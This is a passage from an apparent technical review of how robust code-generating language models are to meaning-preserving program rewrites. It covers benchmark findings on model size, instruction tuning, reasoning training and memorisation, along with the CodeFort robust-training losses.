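The study measured the 10-to-21-point fall in GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. It also ran three reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer, but only with masked names, so it could not measure a fall for them.

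An edit can be classified by what a competent programmer would do with the edited prompt alone. If the programmer would still write a program that passes the original tests, a model's failure is evidence of poor robustness. If the programmer could not tell which program to write, the edit removed information, and if the programmer would rightly write a different program, the edit changed the task. ReCode's function-name changes mostly meet the first condition because they leave the description intact. In the multi-language study, these changes produced average drops of 21% for Magicoder and 33% for Qwen2.5-Coder under the all-five rule.

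### Predicting what a program returns

In output prediction, a model is given a complete program and an input and predicts what the program returns. As in classification, rewriting the program does not change the correct answer, so the results are easier to interpret than those for code completion.

Orvalho and Kwiatkowska (2025), in *Are Large Language Models Robust in Understanding Code Against Semantics-Preserving Mutations?*, applied five rewrites to programs from two benchmarks. CRUXEval contains 800 short Python functions written by a language model, and LiveCodeBench supplied 479 programs from programming contests. The most elaborate rewrite, loop unrolling, takes the last one or two iterations out of a loop and writes them separately below it. The table gives the percentage of CRUXEval programs with a correct prediction for three of the nine models tested.

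| Rewrite | Qwen2.5-Coder | GPT-5.2 | Gemini 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.6 | 86.0 | 76.8 |
| Name replaced with random letters | 64.9 | 87.0 | 66.2 |
| Comparison mirrored | 36.1 | 47.9 | 50.9 |
| `if` and `else` branches swapped | 33.5 | 52.9 | 41.2 |
| `for` changed to `while` | 29.0 | 42.2 | 29.1 |
| Loop unrolled | 16.1 | 23.0 | 24.4 |

Orvalho and Kwiatkowska interpret the drops as evidence that models depend on surface syntax. However, the percentages count distinct programs from each benchmark, and the paper does not report how many programs each rewrite can be applied to. Loop unrolling, for example, cannot be applied to a function with no loop. If such functions stayed in the total, they would count as failures even though the model was never given a rewritten version.

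On CRUXEval, the nine models' original scores range from 24% to 86%, but after unrolling every model keeps between 25% and 32% of its original score. On LiveCodeBench, the models keep between 24% and 33%, with GPT-5.2 falling from 97.1% to 29.0% and Gemini 3 from 100% to 29.6%. Models of such different ability would be unlikely to lose nearly the same fraction of their scores because unrolling confused them. The simplest explanation is that only about 30% of the programs had a loop that the tool could unroll, in which case Qwen2.5-Coder's fall from 59.6% to 16.1% is little evidence of how well it handles unrolled code.

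Renaming can be applied to nearly every program, so it avoids this problem, but its gains may be inflated because the team made up to two variants of each program, which could give a model two chances to succeed. On LiveCodeBench, Qwen2.5-Coder solved 19.8% of the programs after renaming that it had failed as written, and failed about 6% that it had solved as written.

In *How Robustly do LLMs Understand Execution Semantics?*, Spiess, Devanbu and Barr (2026) ran a similar experiment on CRUXEval with 14 models and found much smaller effects for most of them. They changed the programs' structure by swapping operands and branches, converting loops and adding dead code. For renaming, they replaced every identifier with a common but irrelevant name from real Python projects. The 13 models other than GPT-5.2 lost an average of 3.5 points under the structural changes and 2.8 under renaming. An ordinary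 instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 model with 7 billion parameters scored 42.6% on the original programs, 43.0% on the restructured ones and 40.5% on the renamed ones.

GPT-5.2 was the exception, falling from 99.2% to 76.4% after restructuring and to 75.8% after renaming. Gemini 3 Pro also started at 99.2% but fell only to 95.8% after restructuring and 98.4% after renaming. In Orvalho and Kwiatkowska's tests, renaming did not affect GPT-5.2 but lowered Gemini 3's score by 10.5 points. The two studies used different names and prompts, and only Orvalho and Kwiatkowska let models try again after a wrong answer, so neither result depends on the model alone.

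### What names contribute to different tasks

*When Names Disappear* (Le, Pham and colleagues, 2025) compared output prediction with summarisation. The summaries covered code from LiveCodeBench and ClassEval, a set of Python classes with descriptive names, and GPT-4o scored them out of 100. Hiding the names in ClassEval cut GPT-4o's score for whole-class summaries from 87.3 to 58.7. The score of DeepSeek V3, the least affected of four models, fell from 87.7 to 76.7. In one example, GPT-4o identified the original code as a Minesweeper game but described the renamed version line by line, as updates to a grid.

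On LiveCodeBench the average fall was only about three points. Contest programs contain few informative names (the median name is about two characters long, compared with eight in ClassEval), and their purpose is often clear from the algorithm. Much of the fall on ClassEval probably reflects lost information, since a human reader would also find a Minesweeper program harder to recognise without informative names.

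To test output prediction, Le and colleagues selected 37 complex ClassEval samples and 96 complex LiveCodeBench programs and renamed their identifiers in four ways. The table gives pass@1 on LiveCodeBench, averaged over five runs.

| Names | GPT-4o | Qwen3-Coder 480B | DeepSeek V3 | Llama 4 Maverick |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 82.9 | 99.3 | 99.3 | 80.2 |
| Numbered placeholders, such as `var1` | 75.5 | 94.5 | 98.6 | 65.3 |
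| Strings of characters that look alike | 68.7 | 88.4 | 91.8 | 56.4 |
| Terms from another field, such as medicine | 72.1 | 89.7 | 98.6 | 63.9 |
| Misleading names, such as `compute_max` for a sum | 82.3 | 93.8 | 97.2 | 75.5 |

Lookalike names caused the largest average fall, 14.1 points, and misleading names caused the smallest, 3.2. The models seem to have had more trouble keeping similar names apart than ignoring false ones. If they had mainly been inferring a program's behaviour from what its names mean, misleading names should have been the most harmful. ClassEval also showed its largest average fall with lookalike names, but one sample there is worth 2.7 points, so small differences mean little.

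These results help explain why the most harmful rewrite differs between tasks. A summary has to state a program's purpose, which descriptive names often reveal. Output prediction requires a model to follow each step, so having more to track matters more. Spiess and colleagues found that average accuracy fell from 58.5% on runs with at most one decision, such as a loop check or an `if`, to 33.7% on runs with more than 27 decisions. Changing a `for` loop to a `while` loop adds an index that the model must track. In code completion, the model may also have to write the line that increases that index.

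Studies of program repair, where a model fixes a faulty function, disagree about which rewrites do the most harm. De Koning, Asgari and colleagues (2026), in *A Metamorphic Testing Approach to Diagnosing Memorization in LLM-Based Program Repair*, found that renaming alone rarely hurt performance, and that the most consistently harmful change was turning an `else if` into an `if` nested inside an `else`. *HEJ-Robust* (2026) reports its largest performance drops, of 50.5% to 57.3%, from renaming local variables.

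*Robustness of LLM-Generated SystemVerilog Assertions to Semantics-Preserving RTL Transformations* (2026) tested models that write checks for hardware designs. In its tests, redundant parentheses, which have no obvious relevance to the task, broke 21.8% of Qwen2.5-Coder's previously correct results and 27.0% of DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite's. Renaming raised the DeepSeek model's overall accuracy by 9.8 points but broke 19.5% of its previously correct results, so a gain in overall accuracy can hide many new failures.

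### Recall of memorised benchmark answers

A rewrite may also lower a model's score because the model no longer recognises a problem whose answer it has memorised. Public benchmarks often end up in training data. If memorisation explains the drop, the original score was too high, and the score on rewritten code is the better estimate of the model's ability. Robust training would then have less to fix than the size of the drop suggests.

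Le and colleagues tested for recall directly by giving the programs new inputs that should produce new outputs. They counted how often a model gave the old benchmark answer, excluding programs with few possible outputs, such as true or false. On LiveCodeBench, GPT-4o gave the old answer for 13 samples with the original names, 5 with lookalike names and 2 with misleading ones. The counts for Llama 4 Maverick were 9, 5 and 3. DeepSeek V3 never gave the old answer on LiveCodeBench. The old answer appears nowhere in the new question, so recall is the most natural explanation, though a miscalculation could occasionally produce the same value.

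These counts also suggest that recall is not the main cause of the accuracy drops in the table above. Misleading names reduced recall the most but lowered GPT-4o's accuracy by only 0.6 points. Lookalike names reduced recall less but lowered its accuracy by 14.2 points. Llama 4 Maverick shows the same pattern.

De Koning and colleagues compared Defects4J, an older benchmark of well-known Java bugs that predate the models, with GitBug-Java, a newer one whose bugs date from 2023, close to the end of the training data for the three models tested on both. They ran each model ten times on the original version of each bug and ten times on the rewritten version, and kept only the bugs that the model had fixed at least once in their original form.

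| Model | Change on Defects4J | Change on GitBug-Java | Bugs kept from GitBug-Java |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | −4.9 points | +0.3 points | 37 |
| GPT-4o | −4.0 points | +1.8 points | 17 |
| GPT-4o-mini | −5.8 points | −8.7 points | 15 |

The first two rows are consistent with memorisation, but 37 and 17 bugs are too few to rule out a fall of four or five points. Selecting bugs that a model fixed at least once also inflates its original success rate. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of fixing a certain bug on every attempt, however the code is written. It will fix the bug at least once in ten attempts about 65% of the time, and in those cases its observed success rate will average about 15%. Ten attempts on the rewritten code will average 10%, so the study would record a fall of about five points even though rewriting had no effect. This bias should be small for Claude, which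 averaged 77% on the original bugs it could fix. It could account for much of the 7.8-point fall of StarCoder2, which averaged 14%.

De Koning and colleagues also measured how predictable the original code was to four open models, as a sign that the models had seen it before. Performance dropped most for all four on the most predictable fifth of the bugs. For three of them, the drop grew again on the least predictable code, where memorisation is an unlikely cause. Predictable code may just be conventional, so this measure cannot prove that a model saw a particular bug during training.

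GPT-5.2 on CRUXEval is the most unusual case. Spiess and colleagues rewrote the programs and also gave the original programs new inputs. Separately, they reworded the prompt to tell models to track types and consider errors.

| What changed | GPT-5.2 | Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 99.1% | 99.1% |
| Input | 79.6% | 99.4% |
| Program structure | 76.4% | 95.8% |
| Names | 75.8% | 98.4% |
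| Wording of the prompt | 76.2% | 99.4% |

GPT-5.2 scored between 75% and 80% after every change, including the one that altered neither the program nor its input, so its drop on rewritten code was not specific to rewriting. Memorised answers tied to the benchmark's exact wording would produce this pattern, as would an unnoticed difference in how the original test was run. The 99% on the original test also looks unusual because Orvalho and Kwiatkowska reported 86.0% for GPT-5.2 on the unaltered benchmark, even with repeated attempts.

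The newest models in these studies, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3, date from late 2025, so the benchmarks do not yet show whether the stronger models released in 2026 have the same weaknesses.

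## Comparisons across model size, instruction tuning and reasoning training

Developers may not need robust training if models become less sensitive to rewrites as they get larger or after instruction tuning. The clearest evidence comes from pairs of models that differ in only one respect, but these are uncommon because developers usually change a model's size, data and training method together.

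### Swapping two built-in functions

Miceli-Barone, Barez and colleagues (2023), in *The Larger They Are, the Harder They Fail*, designed a test on which some larger models do worse. It relies on the fact that a Python program can reassign the names of built-in functions:

```python
print, len = len, print

def show_size(items):
    """Display how many items there are."""
    len(print(items))    # correct after the swap
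```

The first line swaps the meanings of `print` and `len`, so the usual ending, `print(len(items))`, is now wrong. A correct completion has to change with the prompt, as it does when a variable is renamed.

The team took 1,000 functions from 559 code repositories. For each function, they chose two built-ins, added a line that swapped them, and prepared both the original body, which was now wrong, and a corrected body with the two names exchanged. They compared the probabilities each model assigned to the two bodies instead of having it write code. Their loss increases as the wrong body becomes more probable relative to the correct one. If a model assigns the wrong body 1,000 times the probability of the correct one, the loss is log(1,001) ≈ 6.9. At 10,000 times, it is about 9.2.

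Every model in this experiment preferred the wrong body every time, so accuracy was zero at all sizes and only the strength of the preference varied. The table shows the correlation between loss and model size within each family, with both on a logarithmic scale. A value of 1 means that loss rose steadily as models grew.

| Family | Main training | Correlation of loss with size |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | General text | 0.97 |
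| OPT | General text | 0.94 |
| InstructGPT | GPT-3 plus instruction tuning | 0.94 |
| CodeGen-multi | Code in several languages | 0.46 |
| CodeGen-mono | CodeGen-multi plus more Python | 0.10 |
| FLAN-T5 | Text, then many language tasks | 0.01 |
| Codex | Code | −1.00 |

The larger general-text models were more confident in the wrong answer, but the CodeGen models showed no clear trend. The result for Codex means little because it covers only two model sizes, and any two points lie on a straight line. The correlations measure how regular a trend is, not how steep it is.

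A likely explanation is that larger models predict ordinary Python better, so they give more probability to the ordinary body. The gap between the two bodies' probabilities then widens unless the models also learn to apply the swap. This problem is more specific than general sensitivity to rewrites, because the swap gives `len` a meaning that conflicts with nearly every Python program in the training data. Renaming `i` to `pos` contradicts nothing a model has learned.

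The team also showed chat models both versions and asked them to pick the correct one. Two Claude models were right 10% to 18% of the time, and the larger did better. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were right less than 4% of the time. Guessing would have scored 50%, so the models still strongly favoured the familiar code. All these models date from 2023 or earlier.

### Robust scores and robust drops as CodeGen grows

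The changes in ReCode are less contrived, and CodeGen models can be compared fairly closely on it because they share a design and training data. Zhang and colleagues tested three CodeGen-mono models before giving them any robust training, and Wang and colleagues tested three in the original ReCode experiments. The table averages each model's results over the four classes of change.

| Parameters | Test | Ordinary pass@1 | Robust pass@1 | Robust drop |
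|---|---|---|---|---|
| 350 million | Sampled output, 10 variants | 21.9% | 4.3% | 80.3% |
| 2 billion | Sampled output, 10 variants | 38.1% | 11.7% | 69.2% |
| 6 billion | Sampled output, 10 variants | 44.3% | 13.7% | 69.1% |
| 2 billion | Greedy output, 5 variants | 35.0% | 17.0% | 51.5% |
| 6 billion | Greedy output, 5 variants | 41.9% | 17.4% | 58.5% |
| 16 billion | Greedy output, 5 variants | 45.8% | 21.7% | 52.6% |

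Robust pass@1 rises with every increase in size. The robust drop shrinks between 350 million and 2 billion parameters, but not consistently after that. For example, under syntax changes to HumanEval in the greedy tests, robust pass@1 rises from 11.0% to 15.2% and then 15.9%, while the drop stays between 71% and 73%. The larger model is still the better choice for a developer who wants the most correct programs, but mostly because it solves more of the unmodified problems.

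The effect of model size also differs between classes of rewrite, which the average does not show. In the sampled tests, going from 2 to 6 billion parameters shrinks the drop from 69% to 60% for function-name changes but increases it from 45% to 52% for format changes. For syntax changes, the drop is 96% at all three sizes. A drop this large leaves little room for size to make a difference, especially if some of the variants cannot compile.

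The robust drop can stay the same as models get larger even if larger models are less sensitive on any given problem, because they also solve harder problems. Suppose a small model solves 20 out of 100 problems and still solves 10 of them under every variant. A large model solves the same 20 and 30 harder ones, and under every variant it still solves 16 of the 20 and 9 of the 30. Both models have a robust drop of 50%, but on the 20 problems they share, the large model's drop is only 20%. Comparing the models only on problems that both solve would remove this effect.

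Wang and colleagues suggest that larger models "may risk overfitting", partly because robust relative, the share of problems whose outcome changes, rises with size. Averaged over their tables, it goes from 29% at 2 billion parameters to 36% at 16 billion. However, a low score is poor evidence of robustness, because a model that solves almost no problems has few correct answers to lose. Either InCoder-1B or GPT-J, the two weakest models in the study, has the lowest score in every class.

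Later model families show the same rise in absolute scores. *Granite Code Models* (2024) reports that average robust pass@1 on HumanEval increased from 40.1% for IBM's 3-billion-parameter Granite model to 52.0% for the 34-billion one. The rise was less regular in StarCoder2, where the averages were 41.4%, 40.3% and 52.9% at 3, 7 and 15 billion parameters. The paper concludes that size helps worst-case robustness. However, it gives no ordinary scores for the half-finished solutions used in the syntax and format classes, so readers cannot calculate the drops for those classes.

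The Granite paper's scores also seem to use a more lenient scoring rule than the original ReCode tests. The paper reports a robust score of 44.3% for StarCoderBase-15B under syntax changes, or about 73 HumanEval problems. Zhang and colleagues found that StarCoder, the same model with more Python training, was robust on only 4.2% of HumanEval and MBPP combined, or about 48 problems. One possible reason is that the Granite team took the worst case for each syntax change separately, not across all of them together.

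Rabbi and colleagues compared two sizes each of InCoder and CodeGen-multi in Java, C++ and JavaScript and found that model size did not reliably predict robustness.

Training data can matter as much as size. CodeGen-mono is CodeGen-multi with further training on Python, so the two form a matched pair at each size. In the greedy Python tests, CodeGen-multi's drops were 62%, 63% and 60% at 2, 6 and 16 billion parameters, 5 to 11 points larger than CodeGen-mono's. But on the swapped built-ins, the extra Python training made the models perform worse. Further training on ordinary Python may make a model more robust to a typo or a blank line while also strengthening its tendency to treat `len` as returning a length.

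### Larger and smaller repair models

*HEJ-Robust* includes several sizes of two older model families, PLBART and CodeT5, all fine-tuned by one team to repair Java programs. The paper states that larger models often degrade more than smaller ones, but its results give this claim little support.

The published pass rates also appear to contain an arithmetic error. One of the eight test sets has seven bugs, so any pass rate on it should be a multiple of one seventh, such as 14.3% or 28.6%, but the table lists 12.5%, 22.22% and 30%, which equal 1/8, 2/9 and 3/10. The calculation seems to have divided the number of fixed bugs by the total number of bugs plus the number fixed. The same formula reproduces the figures for the other seven sets if three of them contain slightly fewer bugs than the paper states. Working backwards from the formula gives the number of bugs each model fixed, and the next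 table shows the percentage by which that number fell after each rewrite. Negative values are gains. The table omits the seven-bug set because it is too small.

| Change to the program | PLBART base | PLBART large | CodeT5 small | CodeT5 base | CodeT5 large |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local variable renamed | 58.8 | 60.7 | 62.5 | 57.6 | 58.1 |
| Method renamed | 8.3 | 6.4 | 10.0 | 7.7 | 4.1 |
| Parameter renamed | −5.7 | −4.3 | 7.3 | 1.9 | 3.8 |
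| Loop type changed | 5.9 | 8.3 | 20.5 | 12.0 | 7.1 |
| Operands of `==` or `!=` swapped | 8.3 | 16.8 | 11.0 | 12.3 | 9.9 |
| Log statement added | 5.6 | −2.0 | 7.1 | 12.5 | 1.8 |
| `try`/`catch` block added | 21.7 | 12.9 | 48.1 | 34.2 | 37.5 |

The large model's performance fell more than the base model's in six of the 14 comparisons, or five using the published percentages. CodeT5-large's performance fell less than CodeT5-small's after all seven changes. Many of the differences are only one or two bugs, so the table is weak evidence that size helps and even weaker evidence that it hurts.

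The `try`/`catch` results may also include broken programs. In the paper's example, the change moves a variable's declaration inside the new block, so any line after the block that used the variable would fail to compile, whatever the size of the repair model.

### StarCoder, WizardCoder and instruction tuning

Instruction tuning trains a model on requests paired with good responses. Zhang and colleagues surveyed three public models on ReCode, including StarCoder and the instruction-tuned WizardCoder. Each cell below gives ordinary pass@1, robust pass@1 over five variants, and the robust drop.

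| Class of change | StarCoder | WizardCoder | CodeGen-16B-mono |
|---|---|---|---|
| Docstring | 41.3%, 11.6% (drop 72%) | 53.3%, 20.4% (drop 62%) | 39.2%, 15.8% (drop 60%) |
| Function name | 41.3%, 15.3% (drop 63%) | 53.3%, 29.1% (drop 45%) | 39.2%, 27.0% (drop 31%) |
| Syntax | 59.3%, 4.2% (drop 93%) | 61.1%, 9.9% (drop 84%) | 56.8%, 5.5% (drop 90%) |
| Format | 59.3%, 23.6% (drop 60%) | 61.1%, 28.1% (drop 54%) | 56.8%, 39.6% (drop 30%) |

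The paper prints a docstring drop of 69.7% for CodeGen, but its own pass rates give 59.7%.

WizardCoder has smaller drops than StarCoder in all four classes. Attributing this to instruction tuning requires knowing whether the WizardCoder model in the survey was made from StarCoder. *WizardCoder* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2023) describes two versions, one made from StarCoder with 15 billion parameters and one from a CodeLlama model with 34 billion. Weighting the paper's HumanEval and MBPP scores by the number of problems in each gives an ordinary pass rate of about 53% for the smaller version and 63% for the larger. The survey's figure of 53.3% therefore suggests that its WizardCoder model is the smaller version, which is a fine-tuned copy of StarCoder.

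The improvement probably does not come only from better general ability. On the half-finished solutions, the two models' ordinary scores are close (59.3% and 61.1%), but WizardCoder's robust score is more than twice as high for syntax and 4.5 points higher for format.

However, WizardCoder's training was not typical instruction tuning. Luo and colleagues started with about 20,000 programming exercises and used GPT-3.5 to make them progressively harder and write the answers, producing about 78,000 examples. One of their five ways of making an exercise harder was to add erroneous code to mislead the model, an idea they took from research on attacking code models. WizardCoder may therefore have learned to ignore distracting code by training on such examples, which other instruction-tuning datasets might not contain.

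CodeGen-16B-mono, the oldest and weakest of the three on ordinary prompts, has the smallest drop in every class except syntax. The reason for its advantage is unclear from the survey because it differs from the others in both design and data, but the result shows that differences between model families can be larger than the effect of tuning one model.

Spiess and colleagues tested another pair of base and instruction-tuned models on output prediction. After renaming, the score of the base Qwen2.5 model with 14 billion parameters fell from 22.5% to 16.0%, while the instruction-tuned version's score fell from 48.9% to 47.0%. The base model's scores are hard to interpret because they rose to 27.5% when the team restructured the programs, and the original score was far below the 42.6% of an instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 half its size. The base model may often have failed to give its answer in the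 required form, so its score would not reflect only its understanding of the code.

Instruction tuning had the opposite effect on swapped built-ins. Miceli-Barone and colleagues found that the InstructGPT models did worse than the GPT-3 models they came from. Two later OpenAI models, fine-tuned from a Codex model on English demonstrations, lost Codex's advantage and did worse than the original GPT-3 of the same size. This fine-tuning may have helped the models follow people's requests without improving their ability to interpret unusual code.

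Few other pairs of base and instruction-tuned models have results that can be compared. *On the Adversarial Robustness of Instruction-Tuned Large Language Models for Code* (2024) tested eight instruction-tuned models by adding irrelevant context, erroneous comments and faulty code to their prompts. Robustness varied between the models, but comparing only tuned models cannot show what the tuning changed.

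### Training models to reason before they answer

One way to make a small reasoning model is distillation, which means fine-tuning a small model on worked solutions from a larger one. Spiess and colleagues tested three models distilled from DeepSeek-R1, along with the same models before distillation. They also tested two Nemotron models, which Nvidia made by training instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 models on worked solutions to programming problems. The table gives the percentage of correct output predictions on CRUXEval.

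| Model | Original programs | Restructured | Renamed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math 1.5B | 12.3 | 9.3 | 11.1 |
| The same, distilled from R1 | 40.0 | 40.5 | 35.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Math 7B | 37.0 | 35.5 | 34.4 |
| The same, distilled from R1 | 62.6 | 60.3 | 61.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 37.9 | 34.6 | 34.6 |
| The same, distilled from R1 | 66.1 | 61.7 | 61.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Instruct 7B | 42.6 | 43.0 | 40.5 |
| Nemotron 7B | 47.0 | 37.2 | 44.8 |
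| Qwen2.5-Instruct 14B | 48.9 | 45.7 | 47.0 |
| Nemotron 14B | 68.6 | 57.9 | 66.1 |

Distillation from R1 raised accuracy on the original programs by 26 to 28 points, and most of the gain remained after both kinds of rewrite. It did less to reduce sensitivity to the rewrites. Renaming lowered the distilled models' accuracy by 3.5 points on average, compared with 2.3 for their starting models. As a share of the score on the original programs, the loss was smaller after distillation in five of the six comparisons, but mostly because those scores were higher.

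The Nemotron models were more sensitive to changes in structure than their starting models. Nemotron 7B lost 9.8 points on restructured programs and ended up less accurate than its starting model, which lost nothing. Nemotron 14B lost 10.8 points, compared with 3.2 for its starting model, but remained more accurate overall. Renaming affected both models only slightly. Training on worked solutions can therefore make a model much more accurate without making it more robust, and the source or subject of those solutions may matter.

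Among the proprietary models, GPT-5.2 fell from 99% to about 76% under both kinds of rewrite, while Gemini 3 Pro lost less than 4 points from the same starting score. The much smaller GPT-5 Nano also held up better than GPT-5.2, falling from 97.2% to 87.9% after restructuring and to 93.9% after renaming.

The settings may explain GPT-5.2's drop. Spiess and colleagues used each company's defaults, and OpenAI's interface runs GPT-5.2 without reasoning unless the user turns it on, while GPT-5 Nano reasons by default. The study may therefore have compared GPT-5.2 answering immediately with two models that reasoned first. This would fit GPT-5.2's scores of 75% to 80% under every altered condition, though it would not explain its 99% on the original test. Either way, the drop is not good evidence that reasoning training makes models fragile.

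Other studies of code understanding find that reasoning models are more robust than others but still sensitive to rewrites. *TREAT* (2025) reports that GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were much more robust to code changes than non-reasoning models, although the comparison did not use matched pairs. In *Evaluating Program Semantics Reasoning with Type Inference in System F* (2025), models had to infer the types of functions before and after a renaming. The two most robust models, o3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, kept only 64% and 62% of their original accuracy. Some of this loss may be unavoidable, because a descriptive name can be a legitimate clue to a type.

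Reasoning can also introduce new failures, such as getting stuck in lengthy reasoning about misleading text. A model that answers directly avoids this, though it might still give the wrong answer. *CodeCrash* (Lam, 2025) tested 17 models on 1,279 questions about what programs return or which inputs they received. Structural changes lowered accuracy by more than 14 points on average. Misleading text in the code made reasoning models write two to three times as much, and QwQ-32B produced over 12,000 redundant tokens in response to a false hint.

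All of these tests use questions about a finished program, so they do not show whether reasoning helps a model continue a rewritten one, where the correct answer changes with the rewrite. Reasoning might help there too, for instance if the model notes that the loop index is now called `pos`, but there is little direct evidence. *Structural Anchors and Reasoning Fragility* (2026) notes that the field still lacks systematic comparisons of code generation with and without written reasoning when prompts change.

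Ismailov and Asanova compared reasoning models with ordinary ones on code generation, but they edited the problem descriptions, not existing code. When they replaced ordinary words with obscure terms, the reasoning models passed the original tests 4 percentage points more often, which they count as a fault because it means the models ignored the new wording. When they reversed a key word, the difference was 1.6 points and not statistically significant. Only Claude Sonnet 4, which they ran with and without its thinking mode, comes close to a matched pair. Their other comparisons were between o4-mini and GPT-4.1 and between Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash.

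### High starting scores and memorised answers

Models with very different starting scores are difficult to compare even on the same test. Suppose a rewrite changes the outcome on a random fraction q of programs, turning right answers into wrong ones and wrong into right. A model with accuracy a then scores

a(1 − q) + (1 − a)q = a − q(2a − 1)

If a rewrite has a 10% chance (q) of flipping any result, right or wrong, a model that starts at 99% falls by 9.8 points, one that starts at 65% falls by 3, and one that starts at 50% does not fall at all. All three are equally unstable, but the strongest looks the most fragile because it has almost no failures that a rewrite could turn into successes. In practice, a wrong answer is less likely to become right by chance than a right answer is to become wrong. Still, the effect could account for part of the difference between GPT-5 Nano's losses and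 those of the weaker open models. It cannot explain the gap between GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, which had the same starting score.

Memorisation creates a similar distortion. If a model can solve 60% of a benchmark and has memorised the answers to another 20%, it scores 80% on the original and 60% after a rewrite that prevents recall. This is an apparent relative drop of 25%, although the rewrite did not affect the model's ability. Larger models can generally memorise more of their training data, and fine-tuning adds data that may resemble the benchmark, so larger size and fine-tuning could each increase the measured drop while making the model better.

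Spiess and colleagues tested the open reasoning models on new inputs, where recalling the old answer does not help. Accuracy fell by 1.0 to 2.4 points for the three models distilled from R1, and by 2.9 and 2.2 points for the two Nemotron models. Each Nemotron model lost roughly 10 points on restructured programs, so recall of the benchmark's answers cannot explain most of that loss.

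## A controlled test of robust training in code generators

Comparing public models does not reveal what robust training would add, because hardly any of them received it. Zhang and colleagues tested this directly by training copies of the same code generators on original programs, on a mixture of original and randomly perturbed programs, and on the same kind of mixture with extra losses designed for generators. They call the method CodeFort. The experiment is the main direct evidence on whether the defences for small models also work for large ones, although it leaves out the search for harmful rewrites that defines adversarial training.

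### Pairing each program with an altered copy

CodeFort starts with ordinary code snippets. It randomly chooses up to two perturbations from the ReCode collection, randomly selects details such as a new variable name, and applies the perturbations one after the other. It alters the whole snippet at once, so any renaming is consistent throughout.

The method then marks every token in both versions as U (unperturbed), CF (affected by a context-free perturbation) or CS (affected by a context-sensitive perturbation, which requires later code to change too). Zhang and colleagues illustrate this with letters standing for tokens.

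| Position | Token in the original | Its mark | Token in the altered copy | Its mark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | A | U | A | U |
| 1 | C | CS | B | CF |
| 2 | D | U | X | CS |
| 3 | E | U | D | U |
| 4 | F | U | E | U |
| 5 | G | CF | F | U |
| 6 | H | CF | Y | CF |
| 7 | C | CS | X | CS |
| 8 | I | CS | Z | CS |
| 9 | | | Z | CS |

One context-free change inserts B, and another replaces G H with Y. One context-sensitive change replaces every C with X, and another replaces I with Z Z. For example, C could be a variable called `i` that is renamed `pos`, and I could be a short name replaced by a longer one that takes up two tokens.

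### Learning from dead code without learning to write it

If P(x_i | x_<i) is the probability that the model gives to token i after reading the tokens before it, the ordinary loss for a snippet x is

L(x) = −Σ_i log P(x_i | x_<i)

Plain augmentation replaces a random quarter of the snippets in each batch with their altered copies. Writing x′_j for the altered copy of snippet j, and setting a_j to 1 if the copy replaces the original and 0 if it does not, the loss becomes

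L_aug = Σ_j [ a_j L(x′_j) + (1 − a_j) L(x_j) ]

To avoid teaching the model to write inserted dead code and typos, CodeFort's masked loss skips the tokens marked CF:

L_mask(x′) = −Σ_(i not marked CF) log P(x′_i | x′_<i)

In the example, the sum has eight terms instead of ten because it leaves out B and Y. The model still reads both tokens when it predicts later ones, so it can learn to handle them. The CS tokens stay in the loss because a model that has read X earlier in the program should generate X again.

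CodeFort also uses batch augmentation, which adds the altered copies to the batch and keeps all the originals:

L_batch = Σ_j [ L(x_j) + a_j L_mask(x′_j) ]

A batch of 100 snippets gains about 25 copies, so the copies make up 20% of the enlarged batch.

### Matching predictions on aligned tokens

CodeFort compares a model's predictions on a program and its altered copy by adapting adversarial logit pairing, a defence for classifiers. (Logits are the raw scores that a model converts into probabilities.) It uses only the unperturbed tokens. If the k-th such token is at position u_k in the original and u′_k in the copy, the loss is

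L_pair = Σ_j Σ_k KL( P(· | x′_<u′_k) ‖ P(· | x_<u_k) )

KL(Q ‖ R) measures how far one list of probabilities, Q, is from another, R. It equals Σ_v Q(v) log(Q(v) / R(v)), where v ranges over the tokens in the vocabulary, and it is zero when the lists are identical.

In the ten-token example, the loss pairs positions 0, 2, 3 and 4 of the original with positions 0, 3, 4 and 5 of the altered copy. For the token D, it compares the model's prediction after A C with its prediction after A B X. Zhang and colleagues adjust only the prediction on the copy, moving it towards the prediction on the original.

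This comparison has a flaw if the copy contains a renamed variable. Suppose `i` is renamed to `pos`, and the next token in the reference is `0`, but `i` would also have been plausible. The model gives `i` some probability after the original prompt, and the pairing loss pushes it to give `i` the same probability after the renamed prompt, where it should favour `pos` instead. Leaving the renamed tokens out of the comparison does not prevent this, because the loss still compares probabilities for the whole vocabulary at every other token.

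A second pairing loss deals with names. It hides 10% of variable and function names from the model by blocking its attention to them, and penalises any resulting change in its predictions. If D(x) is snippet x with some names hidden,

L_drop = Σ_j Σ_k [ KL( P(· | D(x_j)_<u_k) ‖ P(· | x_<u_k) ) + KL( P(· | D(x′_j)_<u′_k) ‖ P(· | x′_<u′_k) ) ]

This "name dropout" makes the model rely less on particular names when it predicts the rest of the program. The model can learn to copy a new name only from the CS tokens in the masked loss. The full CodeFort method adds L_batch, L_pair and L_drop with equal weight.

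### Three contrastive losses

Zhang and colleagues also tried contrastive learning, which trains a model to give related inputs similar internal representations and unrelated inputs different ones. Earlier methods called ContraCode and ContraBERT had used it to make encoder models more robust. For two representations a and b, let s(a, b) be their cosine similarity, which is 1 when they point in the same direction. The basic loss for a related pair within a set B is

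g(a, b, B) = −log [ e^(s(a,b)/τ) / ( Σ_(h in B) e^(s(a,h)/τ) − e^(1/τ) ) ]

The subtraction removes the comparison of a with itself. The team set τ to 0.05, so raising a similarity from 0.8 to 0.9 multiplies its term by e² ≈ 7.4.

The three versions differ in what they compare:

- ContraSeq compares whole programs. It averages the model's last-layer representations over all tokens to get h_j for the original and h′_j for the copy, and the loss is Σ_j [ g(h_j, h′_j, B) + g(h′_j, h_j, B) ], where B holds the averages for every program in the batch.
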